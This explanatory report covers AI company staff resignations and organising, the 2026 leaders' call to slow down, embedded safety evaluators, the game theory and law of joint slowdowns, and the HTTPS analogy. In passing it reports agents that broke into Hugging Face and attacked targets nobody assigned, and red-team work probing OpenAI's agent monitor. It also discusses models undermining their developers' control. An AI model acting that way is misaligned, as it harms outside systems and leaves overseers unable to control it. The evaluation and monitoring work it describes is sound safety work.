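Jacob Coxon, one of those on the list, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

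The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Former employees had been giving similar warnings for years, but mostly about OpenAI, while Coxon was leaving Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety. Public support from colleagues who had not resigned also helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

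According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public," and staff at several developers urged their top executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on Saturday Amodei published the essay that began the executives' joint call for a slowdown.

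Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues (Mowshowitz, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*).

Others resigned after Coxon. Robert O'Callahan, who had also signed the July letter, left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports published with each major model. He was less worried about extinction than Coxon was, but he thought OpenAI's culture was careless and that new rules alone would not fix it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

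Two days after Coxon's posts, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff for people who had stayed in their jobs. It aims to help workers act together to hold a company to its safety commitments, and Mishkin encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage. The Coalition is not yet publicly known to have won a concession from a developer.

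### The union proposal

In November the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been talking to the organisers, described in Astral Codex Ten what such a group might do. He doesn't expect AI researchers to form an officially recognised union, which would have to win a majority in a secret ballot. An informal group could be enough, because a company that stood to lose a dozen top researchers would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it to.

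The group could demand that the company hire outside evaluators by a fixed date, as company leaders promised in September, or publish how it divides its computing power. It could also make the company more careful about dismissals like OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October. Alexander also thinks executives might welcome the group. A chief executive's promise is hard to believe when nobody inside the company can enforce it, and becomes more credible if staff have said they will make trouble if the company breaks it.

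Alexander's most ambitious idea is that staff at rival companies could agree to refuse the same work. For example, OpenAI's leaders might order a model design that makes the AI's reasoning harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their own company tried to build it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build it.

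The difficulty is getting enough staff to take part. Alexander suggests that organisers begin with automated research, because it threatens researchers' own jobs and so might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. Events at Meta support his suggestion. In May 2026 employees there started a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models, and more than 1,600 had signed by mid-June (Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). "Pacing the Frontier" had 62 signatures from Meta on its first day. The two drew on different parts of the workforce, but the difference in signatures is very large.

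### Which decisions staff changed

| Company decision | What staff did | Did staff cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google gives up Project Maven, 2019 | Mass letter and some resignations | Yes |
| OpenAI stops silencing former employees, 2024 | One researcher refused to sign; others talked to the press | Largely |
| Google signs a classified Pentagon deal, 2026 | Two letters | No, it went ahead despite them |
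| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, August 2026 | Open letter and private appeals | At most in part |
| Company leaders call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Coxon's resignation and private appeals | Partly, but the share is unclear |

The 2024 decision is less well known than the others. OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and released most former staff from the promise. This was an easy concession because the practice was indefensible once it became public, but it let later critics speak more freely.

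Nolan links the August pauses partly to staff concern. But the break-ins alone would explain the pauses, because a company whose agents have just hacked an outsider has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate. Staff probably had more influence in September. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts, while employees were pressing for a pause. However, Altman had already said in July that developers might have to pace AI, and both companies were also facing alarmed politicians.

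Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks staff objections and public exits have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind them. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their own staff will see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. His argument fits Amodei's account of how Anthropic's rivals take an interest in its safety practices once recruits mention them. It also suggests that staff have an everyday influence on decisions that never becomes public, and so would be missing from any list of visible victories.

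### Resigning or staying

Many people who agree about the danger disagree about whether a worried employee should leave. Mowshowitz argues for leaving on ethical grounds in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He says that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would do it anyway" is not one. He also thinks that public resignations plainly work, and Coxon's case makes it hard to deny that they can.

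Alexander replies that if the campaign for a global pause fails, the companies will build superintelligence anyway, and survival will depend on how carefully their staff do it. If everyone who takes the danger seriously has resigned, the work will be left to people who don't. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post that urges staff to quit, similarly argues that someone who resigns will probably be replaced by a person who is almost as good at the research and cares far less about the risk. The commenter concludes that it may be better to stay and be ready to press for a pause when many employees will do so together.

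If half of the 546 people at Anthropic who had signed by the first evening resigned, and the company replaced them with people who would not have signed, signatories would fall from 9.8% to 4.9% of staff. A later threat to strike would come from half as many people. But 273 resignations at once would be a far bigger event than Coxon's, and might bring about the pause directly.

How people weigh these depends heavily on how well they expect the companies to do if nobody stops them. Alexander gives a really good version of the company-led plan a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks it's wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, careful staff can't do much good inside the companies, so they lose little by leaving.

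The kind of job also matters, though slogans on both sides tend to leave this out. O'Callahan was making AI faster and cheaper, so by leaving he withdrew labour from the part of the work he thought dangerous. When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone who cared whether its safety reports were good. The argument about replacements is much stronger for jobs like Robinson's.

Public resignations also lose their effect with repetition. Robinson began his resignation essay by admitting that such essays had become something of a cliché. An employee can resign only once, whereas one who wins a concession by threatening to resign can stay and check that the company delivers it. Alexander suggests that Astral Codex Ten readers who are thinking of leaving make such a threat, and refers them to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. He also warns would-be whistleblowers that companies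 check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and can easily connect a leak to someone who had complained about the same subject internally.

Staying at a company also carries risks. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed its plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is true, but colleagues considering objecting to a product will have noticed the case.

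### Ten people inside a careless company

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* asks what a small group could do if it stayed at a company that didn't share its concerns. In its scenario, the company pays lip service to AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its models will work against it, while ten employees do. They have few allies and keep their jobs only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Whatever they propose must require few resources and not slow anyone else down, or their colleagues will undo it.

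Shlegeris thinks such a group could still reduce the risk substantially. The ten could gather evidence of danger to change minds inside the company and implement safety measures that outsiders had developed for them. He expects many more people to be worried outside the company than inside it, so outsiders should prepare methods that ten busy people can use.

He imagined the group with 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter who had helped him arrive at the figure explained that ten people out of a research staff of perhaps 1,000 would get 1% if the company divided its computing power equally among researchers. They might get more, because some of what they wanted, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would be useful for other reasons. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%, because safety teams use less computing power than teams that train models,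 and a company that doubts the value of safety work will give them even less. He would raise his guess to 1% if the ten were unusually well chosen.

For a company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic, about $70 billion for the coming year, the three estimates come to roughly $2.1 billion, $700 million and $210 million. Even $210 million would be an enormous budget compared with those for safety research outside the companies, and Shah agreed that the group could do useful work with it.

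Shah's main objection was that, in his experience, almost nothing useful leaves everyone else's work undisturbed. Even asking another team for information takes up its time. Shlegeris's side answered that Google's systems are more complicated than most, but Shah was willing to bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him. Other readers pointed out that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are a nuisance and stop hiring them.

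Shlegeris advises people against quitting when their company has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would carry on the work. The ten people he describes have influence but hardly any leverage, because they keep their positions by never causing trouble. Alexander's proposal depends on staff being willing to cause a lot of trouble, and the same people would find it hard to do both.

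### What the law protects

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven non-union workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without making a specific demand. So Astral Codex Ten is right that the law can protect as few as two researchers, and that a company may not fire them for planning demands together or striking over their working conditions.

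The protection has gaps. First, the Act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees for the company, and the courts have excluded managers too. Many of the researchers who would be hardest to replace, and so have the most leverage, run teams and may have no protection.

Legal protection also depends on what staff demand. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, including legislation, but lose protection when the link to their interests as employees is too weak. Demands about whistleblowing or safety team staffing should be protected. A demand to stop automating research might be, since it concerns the researchers' own jobs. A demand to drop a model because it could kill everyone probably would not be, and Alexander accepts this. Staff could still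 strike over an unprotected demand, but the company could lawfully fire them.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they argue. During a dispute with their employer, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The station fired them, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand in *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953). AI staff take a similar risk if they tell the public that their employer's model is dangerous without connecting this to their own working conditions. In most strikes, a company may also hire permanent replacements, leaving the strikers to wait for vacancies.

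British law, which covers the DeepMind union, protects a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A strike demanding that nobody be made to work on military projects might be protected, but one demanding that Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably wouldn't be.

American competition law gives workers more freedom to act together than it gives companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow their research, they might break the law, because they are rivals and would be limiting what they produce. The Irish Times reports that both companies feared this. Workers who agree to withhold their labour also limit competition with each other, but Congress exempted them because unions can't exist without such agreements and a single employee has little bargaining power against a large firm. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour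 "is not a commodity", and a 1932 law sharply limits the power of federal courts to stop strikes.

Unions lose their antitrust exemption when they combine with employers. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said the exemption covers a union that acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union lost the exemption because it had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere.

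This is awkward for Alexander's plan, because he recommends it partly as a way for staff to make deals when executives can't. If the two chief executives quietly encouraged their staff to agree, the arrangement would closely resemble the one in New York. He concedes that his example may be on the border of legality, and that a tacit understanding between the executives would make it worse. He would still welcome borderline cases, since a lawsuit might last longer than the race to AGI and the publicity would help. Staff have reason to be warier than he is, because companies that win competition cases can claim three times their losses. An agreement is safest if staff start it themselves, keep executives out of it and tie it to their own work.

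### How long the leverage will last

Alexander urges AI company employees to act soon because automated research could begin to make them obsolete as early as next year. Lovely also thinks their power is near its peak. Researchers are trying to automate their own jobs, and if they succeed, they will be the first to lose their leverage.

AI has automated much of programming but less of research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. By the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains. In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its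 own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the main findings.

If Google's researchers and engineers had gone on strike in October, its models could have made about one in eight of the usual code changes without them. On this evidence, a developer still needs its researchers, and a mass walkout would hurt it badly. Code changes are a crude measure of research, though, and the models' share will rise.

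Staff may not lose leverage as fast as their work is automated. As AI takes over routine work, the people who choose what to try next may become more valuable, because the rest of the work has to wait for their decisions. But there will be fewer of them. A company that depends on 50 people instead of 1,000 can pay each of them 20 times as much without spending more, and it can choose them for loyalty. Some readers of Shlegeris's post feared that a company might run its most advanced project with a small trusted group and tell nobody else. The rest of the staff would then lose their inside knowledge as well as their bargaining power.

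Staff who expect to lose their bargaining power should ask for concessions that will outlast it. A month's delay is soon over, and Google abandoned its promise about weapons within seven years. If a contract gave outside evaluators permanent access and let them enforce it themselves, that access would not depend on how many researchers the company still needed.

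## The September 2026 call by AI company leaders to slow down together

A developer's directors or staff can press it to be careful, but they cannot slow its rivals. In September 2026 the leaders of several rival companies said they wanted to slow down together. Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day.

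### What the leaders promised

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, which had drastically sped up progress. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

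In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one possible version, with checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer would have to show that it had particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

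The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives third-party evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China.

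Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called the idea great and wrote that "we will do the same", according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Musk first replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then qualified this, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thought the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

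Only the promise about evaluators was concrete, and only Amodei and Altman made it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's qualification also excludes most of what Amodei wanted, because it would not restrict training or internal use.

The companies' voluntary accord with President Trump followed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating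 ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had opposed the call to slow down, signed it.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic came close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

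Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's report on weapons risks and needs the company's approval to publish. During the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. Ten days after Altman's promise it published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced pilots with four organisations:

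- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
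- **METR** will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI picks the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme is much more restrictive than Altman's promise.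 One of them, Sydney Von Arx, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to interview other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the assessments can't be independent while OpenAI controls so much of what the assessors see. That is a little harsh, since Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain what it couldn't check. But the pilots plainly fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised, because the assessors leave after six weeks and need permission to talk to most staff.

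Evaluators can still find useful information with limited access. METR reported in October that one of its staff and a researcher from another organisation had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, so the September promises expanded an existing practice.

| Company | Response in September | Known action by early December |
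|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown; promised permanent access | Gave METR employee-level access; delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Promised the same access | Began limited pilots with four assessors; paused some training in late September |
| Google | Hassabis supported the direction | Signed the accord; released four Gemini 4 models |
| xAI | Musk agreed, but expected research to continue | Signed the accord |
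| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed coordination | Signed the accord |

The count of Google's releases since mid-October comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own test results, and no company is publicly known to have slowed down because a rival had agreed to do the same.

### When slowing down is worth the risk

The one thing a developer can offer its rivals is to slow down if they do. A simple game shows when such an offer works. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The game is symmetric, so the table gives invented payoffs for only one company.

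| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow, because they get safer AI and keep their places in the market. A company that slows alone loses its place and gains little safety. Write *p* for the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

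Slowing is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* exceeds two thirds. Two companies that sincerely want to slow down together may therefore both race, because each doubts that the other will slow. Public endorsements help by giving each company more reason to expect the others to slow.

A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose a company has four rivals, all of them must slow for the plan to work, and each is independently 90% likely to do so. The chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is just short of two thirds, so the company should race even though it trusts each rival quite a lot. If one of the four is only 50% likely to slow, the chance falls to 36%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since one company's decision to slow would probably make the others more willing.

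Verification can raise *p*, because a company that has slowed can prove it. It also limits the harm from misplaced trust. If evaluators quickly reveal that a rival is racing, the company that slowed can speed up again before it falls far behind. If this raises the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5, the expected payoff for slowing becomes 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), which is higher than for racing whenever *p* is above one third. With four rivals, it would be enough for each to be 76% likely to slow.

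Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors were checking compliance with a treaty, but the AI companies have not agreed on a common limit to pace that anyone could verify. The AI evaluators look for misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards.

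Everything so far assumes that a company would rather slow together than race alone. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner could take most of an enormous market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from slowing. The company should race even if it is certain that its rival will slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both slowed.

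Good intentions can produce the same payoffs. A company that considers itself the most careful, as Coxon said Anthropic's staff do, may place a very high value on being the only one to race. If it does, more trust between chief executives would not change its choice.

Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if cheating has consequences later. Suppose evaluators report every quarter, and a company that catches its rival racing will race from then on. Over two quarters, a company that cheats at the start gets 5 and then 2, a total of 7, while one that keeps the agreement gets 8. But in the last quarter before AGI, nobody can punish cheating later, so a company again does better by racing. If the companies can see that quarter coming, each has a reason to start cheating before the other does. An agreement that rests only on the threat of retaliation is therefore weakest shortly before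 AGI, when it matters most.

### Competition law

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat deals between rivals to limit output as among the most serious violations. An agreement to train fewer models, or to release them later, could closely resemble such a deal.

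A safety motive may not protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and a trade group could not overrule that decision. AI companies would have a similar problem if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

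The law helps explain why the companies began with evaluators. Each company can let evaluators in, or delay a model, on its own. Companies can usually also share safety research and write technical standards together. The legal risk is greatest when they promise each other to hold back, the kind of promise that would also do most to raise *p*. A chief executive can announce a delay and hope that others follow, but even public announcements can count as evidence of an illegal agreement if they look like bargaining.

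Governments could remove this obstacle. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants them to help organise the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. In the US, the existing Defense Production Act might be enough. It gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement so that suppliers of medical equipment could coordinate during the pandemic. A joint slowdown might therefore be possible without a new AI law, provided the administration supported it.

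### Distrust and money

The chief executives have many reasons to distrust each other, including Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. A rival who believes the former directors' testimony that Altman misled them will want to inspect OpenAI before giving up a lead. The limits on the November pilots won't reassure anyone.

Companies' financial plans make it more costly to slow down alone. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing its share listing when Amodei called for restraint, and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. OpenAI was considering a funding round that would value it at $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. Anthropic would also still owe most of its computing bills if it slowed down.

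These costs are a much stronger argument against slowing alone than against slowing together. If every leading company slowed, none would lose customers to a better model, and each could keep selling its existing models. Revenue might still grow more slowly than investors expect, and a company that had borrowed on the assumption that its models would get much better could struggle to pay its bills even if every rival kept to the agreement.

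### China and the American opponents

American companies lead Chinese developers by an estimated six to twelve months, which limits how much time they can gain by slowing without China. If they worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept up their full pace, a 12-month lead would last 24 months. The Americans would do 12 months' worth of work in that time, so they would gain 12 extra months. Amodei's "extra year or two" would therefore use up at least the full 12-month lead.

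Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead with tighter controls on chip exports and seeking an agreement with China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier forward much if the Americans slowed down. This is plausible if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American advances, but the consequences would be bad if he is wrong.

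Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance. China is also proposing its own safety rules, with state-backed standards and outside testing. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might help in a crisis, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China. Amodei shares part of this concern, and opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree about whether the United States can risk giving up some of its lead for safety. Trump's opposition matters more than an ordinary critic's because he could help make a joint slowdown legal.

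Huang argues that more powerful systems are essential to the technology's progress. Delay would do real harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a one-year slowdown will mean that some people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured in time. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably oppose a slowdown for that reason. Nvidia also has a strong financial interest in opposing one, because it sells more chips when developers race. It perhaps has more leverage over the pace of AI than any other supplier, since it might be able to enforce a slowdown by rationing chips.

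Zuckerberg thinks each company should set its own pace, because the threat of lawsuits over harm already gives it a strong incentive to be careful. That threat works fairly well for harm a company can pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, since its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Amodei wants to keep legal liability but doesn't think it is enough by itself.

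### Why Amodei turned to legislation

In June, Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models. His 30 November essay went further and set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would not cap computing power. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could block a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds.

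He argued that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He also described Anthropic's own delays as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In the game, a law that lets a regulator block the model of a company that races would make racing alone less profitable. If racing alone becomes worth less than slowing together, the companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. If they also expect the regulator to act, each can be fairly sure that the others will slow. Fines as small as New York's would be too small to have these effects.

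In the eleven weeks between the two essays, the companies took steps that each could take alone without giving up much. They did not agree on any step that required one company to rely on another. Eleven weeks is a short time, and Amodei had already wanted binding law before he proposed coordination, so his second essay doesn't prove that the first plan had failed. But Amodei, who did the most to start the effort, does not expect voluntary agreement to be enough.

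Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, wrote that Amodei's plan would let established companies that can afford many lawyers write the rules and then shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race.

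The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, but parts of the proposal count against it. The rules would apply only to frontier companies. States could pass stricter ones, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would normally ask for protection from both. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build its successor would also mainly delay whichever company was ahead. The risk of capture is greater in the details that Amodei left open. Few people outside the leading companies know enough to set the thresholds, and a newcomer would have to meet whatever standards those companies had helped to write.

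Others think the proposal is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would reach that conclusion. Someone who already thinks the danger is that great can argue that Anthropic should stop training new models now, or shut down, whatever its rivals do.

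Mowshowitz argues for resigning on the grounds that saying others would carry on is a poor excuse for taking part, and the same moral argument can be made for a whole company stopping alone. A company that stops alone needs no deal with rivals, so it avoids competition law and doesn't have to trust them. Ordinary investors probably couldn't prevent Anthropic from stopping, since its founders can outvote them.

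A shutdown would also be very strong evidence that the company believes its warnings. Sceptics would find it much harder to dismiss a chief executive who gave up a business worth about a trillion dollars than one who warns of disaster and lists the company's shares ten weeks later. A shutdown would attract far more attention than Coxon's resignation did, and Anthropic's rivals would have one less competitor to fear.

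The direct effect on the pace of AI would probably be small, however, because another company would reach the same point within a few months. Anthropic's customers would move to its rivals, and many of its researchers might too, as OpenAI's staff nearly moved to Microsoft in 2023. Its suppliers could sell companies still racing the computing power that Anthropic no longer needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

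The case for a shutdown therefore rests mostly on its political effect, which nobody can estimate well and which Anthropic could test only once. The case for giving up the lead is stronger. Amodei says that a careful company does most to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but he concedes in a footnote that it still has some influence when it is not. Mowshowitz responds that if a company can set a good example from second place, the strategy does not require it to push the frontier forward.

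Anthropic could stay slightly behind the leader, keep its staff and most of its revenue, and continue its safety research on models nearly as capable as the best. Rivals might copy it less often, and it would have to choose not to catch up each time it could. Anthropic has not promised to stay behind. Its current delay depends on whether its own security and alignment work is ready by January, and does not commit it to staying behind if a rival takes the lead in the meantime.

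## Technical standards: web encryption and readable AI reasoning

A joint slowdown requires each company to trust its rivals. Website owners adopted encryption without trusting each other or making an agreement, because a few private organisations made encryption cheap and put unencrypted sites at a disadvantage. Some AI researchers want it to become just as normal for AI models to reason in text that people can read. Most leading companies say they support this standard, but nobody enforces it.

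### How encryption spread across the web

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone along the route, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter the page. HTTPS is the encrypted version. To offer it, a website needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that web address. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but for 20 years most sites other than banks and shops did without it. A certificate typically cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and someone had to install it by hand and remember to renew it. The site's owner gained little, since few visitors noticed the difference.

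Google started with a small reward for HTTPS sites, ranking them slightly higher in search results from August 2014. It said the change affected fewer than 1% of searches.

The price fell after Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address, installs the certificate and renews it automatically every few months. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for 223 million domain names.

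Browsers penalized sites that did not use encryption. In January 2017 Chrome, which then had about half the browser market, began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. Firefox introduced a similar warning the same month. Chrome extended its label in October 2017 to unencrypted pages where people typed anything, and in July 2018 to every unencrypted page. Browsers also limited some features to encrypted sites. Since 2016, for example, Chrome has not shared a visitor's location with unencrypted sites.

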